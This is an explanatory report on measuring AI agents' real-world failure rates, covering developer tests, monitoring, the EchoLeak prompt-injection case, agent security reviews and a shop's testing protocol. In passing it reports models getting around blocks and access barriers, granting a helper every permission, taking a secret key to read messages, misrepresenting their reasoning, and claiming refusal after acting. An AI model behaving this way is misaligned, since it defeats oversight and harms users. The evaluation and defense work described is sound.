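The way a developer collects test cases can favor a new model too. OpenAI builds some of its tests from difficult conversations that its existing models didn't handle well. If an old model and a new one each fail on 50 of the same 1,000 prompts, with no overlap, they are equally reliable, but a test made of the old model's 50 failures would give the old model a score of zero and the new one a perfect score. Such tests are useful for checking whether old faults are gone, but they were poor forecasts in the study by Williams and colleagues. For types of disallowed content, such as hate or sexual content, whose frequency in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the tests on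 difficult prompts predicted the direction of the change in 7 of 13 cases, about what chance would produce.

Developers also train their models on tasks that resemble their tests, which makes it hard to tell how well an improvement carries over to other tasks. For example, OpenAI penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions in training, then tests for both. The version tested may also differ from the one sold to users. Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra, which OpenAI describes as representative of the final one.

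### Evidence against selective reporting

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish results that make their new models look worse. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5, tested as an agent without the usual safeguards, refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. In its card for Opus 5, Anthropic says the model hallucinates slightly more than Opus 4.8, although it is more accurate overall. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about misbehavior than its predecessor's did.

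Developers also correct their mistakes. Anthropic published corrections to its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after release, including one to a wrong setting for one result. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark after finding that it had misconfigured the test. OpenAI often runs its safety tests without the safeguards that customers get, which tends to make its products look less safe than they are.

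OpenAI built some tests after training, so they can't have influenced it. In one, an automatic reviewer has just blocked an agent's action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command, and Astra never did. In another, the agent runs into a barrier such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

These results are better evidence than a score on familiar tasks, and the 19% shows that OpenAI didn't publish only successes. But OpenAI wrote both tests, and they cover only a few kinds of barrier. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a warning to the card that finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

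Developers have published some regressions and corrections, so they don't hide everything unfavorable. But outsiders can't tell from these disclosures how many unfavorable results remain unpublished. To estimate that, they would need a list of the tests a developer planned before it saw any results.

### Replaying past work with a new model

OpenAI's deployment simulation reduces several of these problems by replacing invented test cases with records of real use. Nobody has to guess which tasks matter, and the cases contain fewer signs that they are tests. OpenAI uses this method alongside its other tests.

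The earlier comparison of Astra and Sol on OpenAI employees' coding tasks was a simulation of this kind, in which each model continued past sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, so another language model simulated the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues describe making these responses believable by letting the simulator see the original session, a copy of the code from that time, and examples of past tool calls and their results. The simulator can also look things up in online services without changing anything.

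The researchers checked the realism by showing a judge model a real continuation and a simulated one. If the judge can't tell them apart, it will pick the simulated one as real 50% of the time. In the study by Williams and colleagues, this rate rose from 11.6% to 49.5% when the simulator had all of these aids. The rate was 42.6% in Astra's simulation.

Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than Sol, although flags for searching for credentials became more frequent. In one flagged case, an employee had asked Astra for an hourly helper to monitor code checks and fix failing tests. Astra gave the helper every available permission in the connected chat, code and task systems, and turned off approval for individual actions. In another case, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

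Evaluation awareness was lower than in most traditional tests, but it still appeared in the reasoning of 9.6% of Astra's runs, 2.8% of Sol's and 0.76% of the original sessions. Serious flags still fell by 57% when OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model stated that it was aware of being tested, so stated awareness doesn't explain the improvement.

The monitor relied on the models' written reasoning to detect misbehavior, and in OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. The monitor may therefore have missed some misbehavior, which could explain some of the missing flags. This is less of a concern for highly destructive actions, which OpenAI says a monitor can usually detect without the reasoning.

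OpenAI also cautions that the result mainly indicates risk inside the company, because its employees use Codex differently than its customers do. For example, an engineer who asks for a code fix gives the agent different tools, and different opportunities to misuse them, than a shop that lets it issue refunds.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, compared simulations with real use for several releases of ChatGPT models. They replayed conversations from the previous model, predicted how often the new one would misbehave, and applied the same automatic graders to real conversations after release. For GPT-5.4, they registered predictions for 20 kinds of misbehavior in advance and revised them after the release, but before anyone on the team had seen the real rates.

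The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for the tests on difficult prompts. Its one mistake was predicting that disallowed sexual content would fall from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, when the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 responses. The size of the rates was harder to predict. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than assuming no change from the previous model in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was more useful for behavior that changed a lot, where it was more accurate than that assumption in 8 of 11 categories.

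The largest error involved the browser tool, which some GPT-5 models use as a calculator while acting as if they had searched the web. The simulation predicted this in 1.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. The main cause seems to have been differences between the simulated environment and the real product. The researchers estimate that without such differences, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

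The researchers corrected an error in the registered data that had favored their method. They reported that the corrected results didn't support their main hypothesis, that simulation beats assuming no change.

This check provides little evidence about agents with third-party tools because it covered ordinary ChatGPT conversations and left out Codex, the API, business accounts and conversations with attached files. For Codex, replaying sessions with the model that originally produced them gave rates of misbehavior similar to the real ones. That suggests the simulator is realistic, but it doesn't test a forecast for a new model. The change log of Astra's card runs to 29 September, almost four weeks after release, and lists no comparison of the 53% forecast with real use.

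Williams and colleagues also repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, which gives a rough idea of what happens when the replayed conversations come from different users. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That is a surprisingly small increase for such old data, but both collections consist of chats. The difference between how OpenAI's engineers use a model and how a shop's customer service uses it could be much larger.

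Even a perfect simulation can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. New tools are even harder to test, because a developer can't replay sessions with a connector that nobody has used yet. The developer has to go back to inventing test cases or wait for the first customers to connect the tool.

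## What do records from real use show?

Once customers connect a new tool, records show the developer how they actually use it. These records include cases such as a database with two customers of the same name, an employee's badly worded request, and refunds of real money. They also include the effects of people stepping in. If a shop employee corrects a wrong address before a reply goes out, the customer gets a good reply, so a failure rate based on the replies sent describes the assistant and the employee together.

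Estimating a failure rate requires a count of failures, a count of opportunities to fail, and an estimate of the chance that someone detects a failure. Published records usually lack at least one of these.

### From a count to a rate

Suppose the shop's assistant answers 10,000 emails in a month and sends 40 of the replies to the wrong customer, a failure rate of 0.4%. A monitor checks every reply but catches only half of these failures. The shop therefore counts 20 and calculates a rate of 0.2%, half the true one. If the monitor raises no false alarms,

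observed rate = true rate × chance of detection.

False alarms, by contrast, raise the figure. A monitor that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 correct replies would add about 10 flags, and a shop that didn't check the flags would count 30 failures.

A better monitor can make a more reliable assistant look less reliable. If the next version of the assistant fails 0.3% of the time, but a new monitor catches 80% of failures, the observed failure rate rises from 0.2% to 0.24%. Missed failures also matter when the records show none. If the monitor misses half of all failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after 3,000 emails with no detected failures doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%.

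The shop can estimate the chance of detection by planting known mistakes and counting how many the monitor flags, although planted mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones. It can also estimate the total number of failures by comparing the monitor's findings with customer complaints. Suppose the monitor finds 20 misdirected replies, customers complain about 16, and 8 are on both lists. The monitor caught half of the failures that customers reported, so if it does equally well on the others, the total is about 40. The total is higher if both methods tend to find the same obvious mistakes.

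The rate depends just as much on what counts as an opportunity. If the assistant also issued 3 unrequested refunds that month, the rate is 0.03% if each of the 10,000 emails counts, or 0.6% if only the 500 refunds count. An owner deciding whether to require approval for refunds would want the second figure.

### Developers' own monitoring

Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5 reports results from monitoring the model in internal use. The model tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single outputs from the model). It did so to complete the user's task rather than to pursue a goal of its own. Answers that misrepresented how the model had reached them, counting only cases above a certain severity, also appeared in fewer than 0.01% of completions. Attempts to get into a service by illegitimate means were rarer still. The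 monitoring found no overtly malicious actions and no long-running deception.

The figure comes from monitoring internal traffic, which included some evaluation transcripts and covered earlier versions of Opus 5 as well as the final one. It therefore combines real use with testing, and the model that customers got with earlier versions. Automated software checked the transcripts afterwards, so it could count the attempts but not stop them.

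A rate per completion can also be much lower than a rate per task. If each task takes 100 completions and each attempt happens in a different task, a rate of 0.01% per completion means that 1% of tasks involve an attempt. If some tasks involve more than one attempt, the share of tasks is smaller. Anthropic doesn't give the number of completions or tasks, so readers can't calculate this share.

The card also doesn't state what share of such behavior the monitoring catches. It refers to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) for a description of the system, but that report concerns an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic discloses there that it found errors in its monitoring and other processes. It did not consider them a significant safety risk at that model's level of capability, but wrote that this standard of rigor would be insufficient for more capable models. It also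 hoped to extend the monitoring's coverage.

In September, Anthropic gave the same ceiling, fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, for Mythos 5.1. Some of those cases involved overstating what the user had authorized. Readers can't tell from the two cards whether the newer model behaves better, because rates of 0.009% and 0.0001% would both be below the ceiling even though the first is 90 times the second.

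User complaints reveal other failures. People who tried Opus 5 before its release reported that it confidently made unsupported claims, sometimes based on invented data, and often retracted them later. Some outside users also found that it did less than they had asked. Users can easily notice a retraction. But in one monitored case, the model broke a rule about how to fetch web pages and didn't tell the user, who would not have known to complain.

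Anthropic had another model, Mythos 5, compare a draft of this part of the card with the company's internal records. Mythos 5 judged that the draft understated internal measurements of confident claims that Opus 5 later withdrew. Anthropic revised the draft, but the published summary of complaints still has no rates.

Some developers publish counts without any measure of how much their models were used. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025. If the next figure is higher, the cause could be more misuse, more users or better detection.

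### What 177,000 tools reveal about exposure

Outsiders can see which tools people publish and download, but not developers' traffic. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers, covering November 2024 to February 2026. A language model sorted them into perception tools (which read data), reasoning tools (which analyze it), and action tools (which change something outside the agent). Human experts agreed with 81% of the model's labels.

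Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. Among servers from registered companies, it rose from 21% to 71%. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. The number of servers with payment tools grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

If developers chose tools to test by randomly sampling published tools, they would under-represent action tools, which make up only 36% of published tools but a much larger share of downloads.

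A shift toward action tools can also raise an agent's overall failure rate without any change in the agent. Suppose an agent fails in 1 of 1,000 calls to tools that only read or analyze, and in 10 of 1,000 calls to action tools. If action tools went from 27% to 65% of its calls, its overall failure rate would double, from 3.4 to 6.9 per 1,000 calls. The agent would appear to have gotten worse unless the developer reported the two rates separately.

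However, downloads don't measure how often a tool is used, because an agent might call it thousands of times after one installation, or never. Stein had download data for only 3,854 of the servers, and assigned each server's downloads to all of its tools, whether or not anyone used them. The data also leave out servers that run remotely and the ready-made connectors in chatbots, which a small shop would most likely use. Software development and other IT work account for 90% of server downloads, compared with 5% for business management, finance and customer service combined. Stein cautions that the figures may mostly show what developers are trying out.

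The study measures exposure but doesn't count failures. Anthropic's monitoring provides a rate of misbehavior but doesn't break it down by tool. The two sets of results can't be combined because they cover different users and different software.

### A review of 100 agents

Another way to check developers' claims is to look for public evidence that their defenses exist and work. In *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026) did this for 100 agents, from coding tools to voice assistants, and found that 83% of claimed defenses were not publicly verifiable.

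The reviewers gave each agent up to three points for each of five defenses: filtering inputs, isolating the agent, controlling its actions, filtering outputs, and monitoring. Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* explains how the evidence limits the points.

| Best evidence for the defense | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Public research, open code or, in support, a compliance certificate | 3 |
| Technical documentation from the vendor | 2 |
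| Inference from the agent's design | 1 |
| None | 0 |

The 83% is a share of the points awarded. It doesn't mean that 83% of the agents lack verified defenses or that 83% of the defenses failed a test. Claims with no evidence earned no points, so the 83% doesn't include them. Neelou told Help Net Security, in *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar*, that independent verification here means evidence from public sources, not confidential documents from the vendor. So a filter that passed a rigorous but confidential outside test would count as unverified.

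AI models gathered the evidence and calculated the scores, and people reviewed the results the models flagged. The models scored each agent in its default settings, so a customer who switches on more safeguards may be better protected than the score indicates. The reviewers excluded agents with too little public security evidence, so the unverified share for all agents on the market could well be higher than 83%.

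Adversa AI's *AIRQ* (2026) announces the review and calls it independent. Adversa AI led the work and, as a security company, benefits if buyers worry about agents.

The review's overall score is harder to defend than the 83%. It combines exposure to attack (*A*), the damage a hijacked agent could do (*B*) and the points for defense (*D*):

score = *B* × (*A* × *D*/7 + 5) / (*A* + 5).

When an agent has seven points for defense, the fraction equals 1 and the score equals *B*. Suppose two agents have seven points each, but one has a *B* of 7 and the other a *B* of 3.5. The first can do more damage, yet its score of 7 means "minimal risk" under the suggested reading, while the second agent's 3.5 means "high risk". Adversa AI designed the score to reward capability that has matching defenses, so the formula works as intended, but a buyer who reads the score as a safety rating could choose the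 more dangerous product.

The findings about logs bear more directly on failure rates, because many agents, including most coding and office assistants, act under the user's own identity. If a malicious email makes such an agent issue a refund, the shop's log records the refund as issued by the employee. The shop could then have a record of every refund and still be unable to count those caused by attacks. Neelou and colleagues also found that 37% of the agents scored well on monitoring but poorly on the defenses that prevent or limit harm.

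### EchoLeak: what one incident can prove

In January 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's internal data. The flaw, known as EchoLeak, let an outsider obtain private data by sending a single email, without the user clicking on anything. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack got past several safeguards in turn, including Microsoft's filter for prompt injection. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, reported on 11 June that the fix had reached customers.

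EchoLeak, a single working attack, is enough to refute a claim that no email can make Copilot disclose data, at least for the version that Aim Labs examined. It also shows that several safeguards can all fail against the same attack. The shop's assistant reads strangers' emails and customers' records, so EchoLeak is a good reason to test it for the same kind of leak.

The case doesn't show how often such attacks succeed, because nobody has published how many Aim Labs tried or how many similar emails failed against Copilot. It doesn't show that the current version is vulnerable, or that other companies' assistants are, although Willison had seen related attacks in a dozen products. It also doesn't show that anyone lost data. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports no evidence of malicious use, but how reassuring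 that is depends on how likely a victim was to notice an attack. The article gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, which measures how bad an attack could be rather than how common attacks are.

A single incident can be evidence about a rate if we know how many emails the model handled. Suppose a developer claims one leak per million emails, and a shop has a leak among its first 1,000. If the claim were true, the chance of this would be about 0.1%, so the shop would have good reason to doubt it. But if 10,000 shops had each received 1,000 emails, about ten of them would have had a leak even at the claimed rate. A journalist who heard only from those ten would get a very misleading impression of the rate, so the count has to include customers without incidents too.

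### Crashes per mile

Driverless taxis show what can be measured with a fuller record. Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were in about 180 crashes with a reported injury, or 0.67 per million miles. Human drivers would have had an estimated 3.77 per million miles, or roughly 1,020 over the same distance, so Waymo's rate was 82% lower.

Among other adjustments, Waymo raised the human crash rate because human drivers don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police, while Waymo has to report its crashes under a federal order. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56 per million miles, and the reduction would be 74%. The conclusion therefore holds even if the estimate of unreported crashes is badly wrong.

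The human figures also exclude freeways and give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on the comparable roads in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Without the weighting, a company that drove mainly in Phoenix could look safer than the average driver just because of where it operated.

Waymo did this analysis itself, but it publishes the identification numbers of the crash reports so that others can repeat it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety separately studied about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the institute found that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four cities, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin. Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes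 in Austin. Both Austin results can be right because they cover different years and kinds of crash.

Even this record supports only a limited claim. Analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads that have already been mapped (Quartz, 2026), so the record is not evidence of how they would perform on rural roads.

### What is missing for agents

Agents have no agreed unit of use comparable to miles driven for cars. Tool calls are easy to count, but the count treats reading a parcel's status the same as refunding an order. Completed tasks are closer to what customers care about, but one task may take two steps and another 200. A useful record would count opportunities separately for each type of action, such as refunds, messages to outsiders and deletions.

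Failures are also harder to define than crashes. An injury is usually apparent to the people involved, whereas a refund looks the same in the payment system whether or not the employee wanted it. The developer may see that its model called the refund tool, but only the shop knows what the employee asked for. A human benchmark would be difficult to build because few shops record how often their employees refund the wrong order.

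Waymo's figures also depend on the duty to report every injury crash. None of the agent records described above comes from a comparable duty to report every failure of a given kind. Incident reports on agents mostly describe flaws, listing the product, the type of weakness, its severity and whether a fix exists. Developers can turn these descriptions into new tests, and customers can check whether they use an affected version. The reports rarely include how many customers used the product or how many tasks it completed without trouble.

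Counts of reported flaws can mislead, because researchers find more flaws in the products they study most. Neelou and colleagues advise buyers to treat a clean record as "unexamined, not safe". Their own scoring still partly favors unstudied agents, because a published vulnerability raises an agent's exposure score, while an agent that nobody has studied gets no such penalty.

Incident reports give some indication of where real harm has occurred. Neelou and colleagues found that confirmed real-world compromises were concentrated in connectors, software packages, marketplaces and the platforms that agents run on. Most evidence of planted instructions leading to harmful actions came from laboratories and hired testers. Attackers may find ordinary software flaws easier to exploit. Hijacked agents may also go unnoticed more often, because their actions appear in the logs as the user's.

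Developers already have, or could collect, data that would help readers estimate how often their models fail in real use. For each type of action, they could publish the number of calls, the number of confirmed failures and the share of failures planted as tests that their monitor caught. If a developer reported 12 confirmed failures in 400,000 refunds and a monitor that caught 60% of planted failures, a reader could estimate about 20 failures, or 1 in 20,000 refunds. The estimate would still miss refunds that the shop considered wrong if they looked normal to the developer.

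## How can a buyer test the claim on its own setup?

A buyer can test the assistant on its own work and count the failures before any customer depends on it. Suppose the shop wants to connect version 4.1 of its assistant to its email, customer records and a refund tool, and the vendor advertises the assistant as safe and reliable for customer service. A short demonstration would prove little. *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (2026), in which agents build engineering simulations, points out that three successes in three tries are compatible with a success rate as low as 29%.

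### What the vendor's evidence leaves out

The shop first compares the vendor's published test with its own configuration. The details below are invented.

| | Vendor's test | The shop's setup | Left untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Version 4.1 | Version 4.1, with an older model as fallback | Replies from the older model |
| Harness and safeguards | Vendor's app, injection filter on | The shop's own software on the API, no filter | The shop's software, and attacks the filter would have stopped |
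| Tools | Mail connector A | Connector A, customer database B, refund tool C | B, C and the combination |
| Permissions | A person approves every email | Replies go out without approval | Mistakes a person would have caught |
| Failures counted | Data leaks under attack | Leaks, wrong refunds, wrong answers, false reports | Everything except leaks |

VentureBeat advises buyers to have the vendor confirm in writing which published figure applies to their integration. The harness alone can make a large difference. When Zheng and colleagues kept GPT-5.1 and changed only the harness, the average share of ordinary tasks completed through gateways that show the agent every tool rose from 75% to 87%.

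The success rate of attacks also varies with the type of work. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked agents in 14 fields. Indirect attacks on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25.2% of the time overall, but 40.6% in customer relationship management, which is close to the shop's work. Neither figure shows how often attacks would succeed in everyday use, because the researchers used attacks that had already worked on another agent.

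The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cybersecurity agencies, advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An assistant that reads customer records and pays out money goes beyond that advice. The shop can limit the damage by setting the refund tool to pay only the original card and never more than the order cost.

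### Failures, pass rules and tasks

The shop writes down what counts as a failure before it runs any tests. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026) recommends doing the same for a company's support assistant, so that nobody can adjust the standard to fit the results.

| Severity | Examples | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | A refund nobody asked for, customer data sent to a stranger, a change the shop can't undo | Failure rate below 1%, with 95% confidence |
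| Moderate | A wrong delivery date, a false report that a reply went out | Failure rate below 5%, with 95% confidence |
| Minor | Clumsy wording | None |

Under the confidence-limit method described earlier, the shop can meet the 1% rule with 299 independent trials and no severe failures, or with 473 and at most one. *DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) reports a test at an aerospace manufacturer in which an agent met the experts' criteria in all ten runs of one task. Those ten runs support only the claim that the agent's failure rate on that task is below 26%.

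An assistant that fails on 1 in 1,000 emails has a 74% chance of passing the shorter test and a 92% chance of passing the longer one, so the shop chooses the longer test, which has 473 trials. If the shop instead ran the shorter test first and extended it after a failure, an assistant with a failure rate of exactly 1% would have a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. In 473 trials, the 5% rule allows up to 15 moderate failures.

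The shop draws 473 emails at random from the past year, with no more than one about any single incident, because fifty complaints about the same lost van would mostly test the same thing. If 5% of emails lead to a refund, this batch contains about 24 of them, and finding no failures among those 24 is compatible with a failure rate of almost 12%. The shop therefore draws another 473 emails that ask for refunds and applies the rules to each batch separately.

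An employee records the correct outcome for each email, including what should stay unchanged. Copying last year's decision isn't enough, because it may have been a mistake.

The shop keeps another 100 emails for adjusting its prompts. If it kept changing a prompt until the assistant passed the test emails, the result would be weak evidence of how the assistant would handle new ones. *READY or Not* (2026), a method for approving business agents, similarly sets its thresholds on one group of cases and freezes those thresholds before testing on another.

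### A copy of the shop

The trials run on copies of the tools, where a wrong refund costs nothing. Chen and colleagues offer an open platform with copies of Gmail, the Salesforce customer database and PayPal. The copies' MCP tools have the same names, descriptions and inputs as the originals, and a tester can reset the copies to the same state before every trial. The platform and its tasks took about 16,000 hours of expert work and $120,000 in API fees, so the shop should reuse whatever it can. If the platform doesn't include database B, the shop has to build a copy or ask the supplier for a test account. It should also make the same few harmless calls to the real tool and the copy, then compare the results, since simulated tools don't always work as described.

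The shop replaces names, addresses and card numbers with false ones but keeps the details that make the work difficult, such as two customers with the same name or an order it has already refunded. Some records should be empty. *Read and Ignore* (2026), which tests agents in simulated public services, warns that good behavior in a scenario full of content doesn't show how an agent behaves when there is little to read. Outgoing mail goes to a local mailbox, and the test copy has no connection to the internet or to real payments.

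The shop can use open testing software to run the trials and keep the records. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science names two such programs, Inspect and Moonshot (a Singaporean project, unrelated to the developer of Kimi). The network's guide doesn't cover tests of agents, but it refers readers to other sources for them, including an example protocol from METR.

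### Running the trials

The shop runs the assistant on each of the 473 general emails four times from the same starting state: with all three tools, without the refund tool, without the customer database, and without permission to send. In the last case, the harness saves the reply as a draft. For each comparison, the shop counts only emails that the assistant can handle in both of the setups being compared.

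Suppose the assistant gives nine wrong delivery dates and issues a refund that nobody requested when it has all the tools, and gives eight wrong dates without the refund tool. The refund tool then has little visible effect on the answers, and the shop could prevent the severe failure by requiring approval for refunds, without giving up the whole product.

In another 100 trials, the shop breaks the tools on purpose. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend this kind of "chaos testing" before deploying an agent. The most important fault to test is probably a refund that goes through but whose confirmation gets lost, because an assistant that tries again pays the customer twice.

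The shop also adds hostile text to emails, order notes and tool results in 60 scenarios, without changing the customer's legitimate request. A tester gets ten attempts at each scenario and can revise the attack after each one. The shop reports these results separately because it can't draw a random sample of future attacks. If no attack succeeds, the shop can be 95% confident that an attacker with the same skill and number of attempts would succeed in at most 4.9% of similar scenarios.

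### Checking what happened

After each trial, software compares the mailbox, the database and the payment records with their state before the trial. It checks for the expected change and for any other change, then compares what it finds with the agent's own report.

In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that did what its user asked but also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal. A test that checked only the user's request would have passed this agent. An agent's final message can be just as misleading. Chen and colleagues found that agents built with OpenAI's and Google's toolkits often carried out a harmful action and then replied that they wouldn't do it, so a scorer that checked only the reply would have counted it as a success.

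Asking people whether the conversation went well is also no substitute for checking the outcome. In *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), a panel of three people rated 150 customer-service conversations from τ²-bench. The customer's task had failed in 57.5% of the conversations the panel rated as satisfactory, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample, so a good rating was no guide to success. An AI judge that could see the tool calls and the customer's goal did better. In a larger set of conversations, 20.0% of those it accepted had failed, compared with 40.2% overall. The shop could use such a judge to assess the wording of replies, after checking a sample of its verdicts by hand, but the payment records are better evidence of a refund.

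### After 0, 1 or 5 severe failures

| Severe failures | 95% upper limit, 299 trials | 95% upper limit, 473 trials | Result under the shop's rule (473 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.6% | Pass |
| 1 | 1.6% | 1.0% | Pass |
| 5 | 3.5% | 2.2% | No pass |

If the general batch has no severe failures, the shop can be 95% confident that the severe failure rate is below about 0.6% for emails like last year's in this configuration. At 10,000 emails a month, that could still mean up to about 60 severe failures. A perfect score therefore justifies a cautious start, but not leaving the assistant unsupervised.

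The assistant still passes with one failure, but someone should read the transcript. If the shop then changes a prompt to prevent a repeat, it needs to test the new configuration on new emails.

Five failures in 473 trials don't prove that the true failure rate is above 1%; that would take ten. *AgentAssay* (2026), a testing method for agents, has an "inconclusive" verdict for such cases. It gives the example of an agent that passes 45 of 50 trials when the required pass rate is 85%. That agent's true pass rate could be anywhere from 79% to 96%. The shop should still not release the assistant, because it decided in advance to require evidence that the failure rate is no higher than 1%. If all five failures involve customers with the same name, there may be a simple fix that the shop can test on a fresh batch.

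### A limited release

Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend increasing an agent's access and independence in steps, with a way to go back. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, known as IMDA, also recommends a gradual rollout with continuous monitoring. The shop might use these stages:

| The assistant may | An employee | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
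| Draft replies and propose refunds | Checks everything before it goes out | At most 1 severe mistake in 950 drafts |
| Send routine replies | Approves every refund and checks a sample of replies | No severe mistakes in 3,000 proposed refunds |
| Make refunds of up to $20 | Approves larger refunds | |

The 950 drafts support a rate below 1 in 200, and the 3,000 refunds support a rate below 1 in 1,000. At 500 refunds a month, the middle stage lasts six months. A shop that finds this too slow can keep approving refunds indefinitely.

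Approval works only if the employees notice mistakes. *READY or Not* calculates the combined result as

overall success = share handled alone × agent's success rate + share reviewed × reviewers' success rate.

The method's confidence limit covers only the agent's part, because the method assumes a success rate for the reviewers. Suppose the assistant handles 80% of emails alone and gets 99% of those right. If the reviewers get 98% of the rest right, the overall rate is 98.8%, but if they get only 90% right, it falls to 97.2%. This assumption is worth checking because the human testers in Anthropic's auto mode study let most of the clearly dangerous commands through. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues also warn that supervising an agent can become exhausting. The shop can test its reviewers by occasionally inserting a wrong refund proposal and blocking the payment if someone approves it.

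The assistant needs its own account, so that the logs show which refunds it made and which employees made, and it should have no permission to edit the logs. The logs record every call, result and approval, as well as the configuration details listed earlier. After a severe failure, the assistant returns to the previous stage while someone investigates.

Bodhwani and colleagues recommend rechecking an evaluation when the configuration changes rather than on a fixed schedule. Because outside tools can change without notice, the shop could also run the same 100 tasks every month. Each run would have a 95% chance of revealing a new fault that affects 3% of emails, but only a 39% chance of revealing one that affects 0.5%.

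### Costs and blind spots

The test takes about 3,000 runs. Staff time may cost more than the model. If an employee needs ten minutes to work out the correct outcome for each of the 946 emails, that alone takes four working weeks. A very small shop could leave out the refund tool, have a person send every reply, and settle for 59 trials without a severe failure, enough to support a severe failure rate below 5%.

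A test built from last year's emails contains no questions about next year's products and no new kinds of fraud. Because every trial starts from a fresh state, the test also misses problems that build up over a long day, for example in the assistant's memory. The false data may reveal to the model that it is being tested. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners acknowledge that current security tests for agents only partly capture real conditions and can be sensitive to small changes in wording.

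The test will also miss most rare failures. A failure that affects 1 in 10,000 emails has only a 9% chance of appearing in one run through all 946 test emails, but it would happen about once a month at the shop.

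## What can outside evaluators and regulators check?

A shop can test an assistant on its own emails, but it usually can't switch off the vendor's filters, read the model's reasoning or find out which test results the vendor left unpublished. Outside evaluators can sometimes do these things, but how much they can confirm depends on the access the developer gives them.

### What each kind of access can confirm

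An evaluator with an ordinary account can measure how often the finished product fails on stated tasks with stated connectors, and can refute an absolute claim with a single working attack like EchoLeak. But when an attack fails, the evaluator often can't tell whether the model ignored it or a filter removed it. The test questions also pass through the developer's servers, so the developer could collect and train on them. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had no more than this access at the end of 2025. Open-weight models are an exception because nobody needs permission to examine them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its 2025 tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models as having no company involvement.

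Developers also pay outsiders to report faults. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) describes a public OpenAI program that covers hijacked agents and risks from MCP. The harmful behavior must be reproducible at least half the time. An attack that works in one try out of ten doesn't qualify, even though an attacker who made 15 independent tries would have a 79% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers must also follow the terms of service of the companies whose tools they use, which may forbid the test that would reveal a fault.

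OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, attacked the released version of ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, after early access had helped it understand the design. CAISI found two software flaws and at first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. A test of the model alone would have missed the software flaws, and an ordinary software test might have dismissed them.

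If the developer lets the evaluator switch safeguards on and off, the evaluator can run the same attacks with and without each filter to measure how many it stops. This can confirm a claim that a filter stops most attacks that would otherwise succeed. It can also show that a test was weak because the safeguard had almost nothing to block, as in the test of Claude Code's auto mode. The evaluator still can't confirm that customers get the same settings, or even the same model if the test used an early version. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*.

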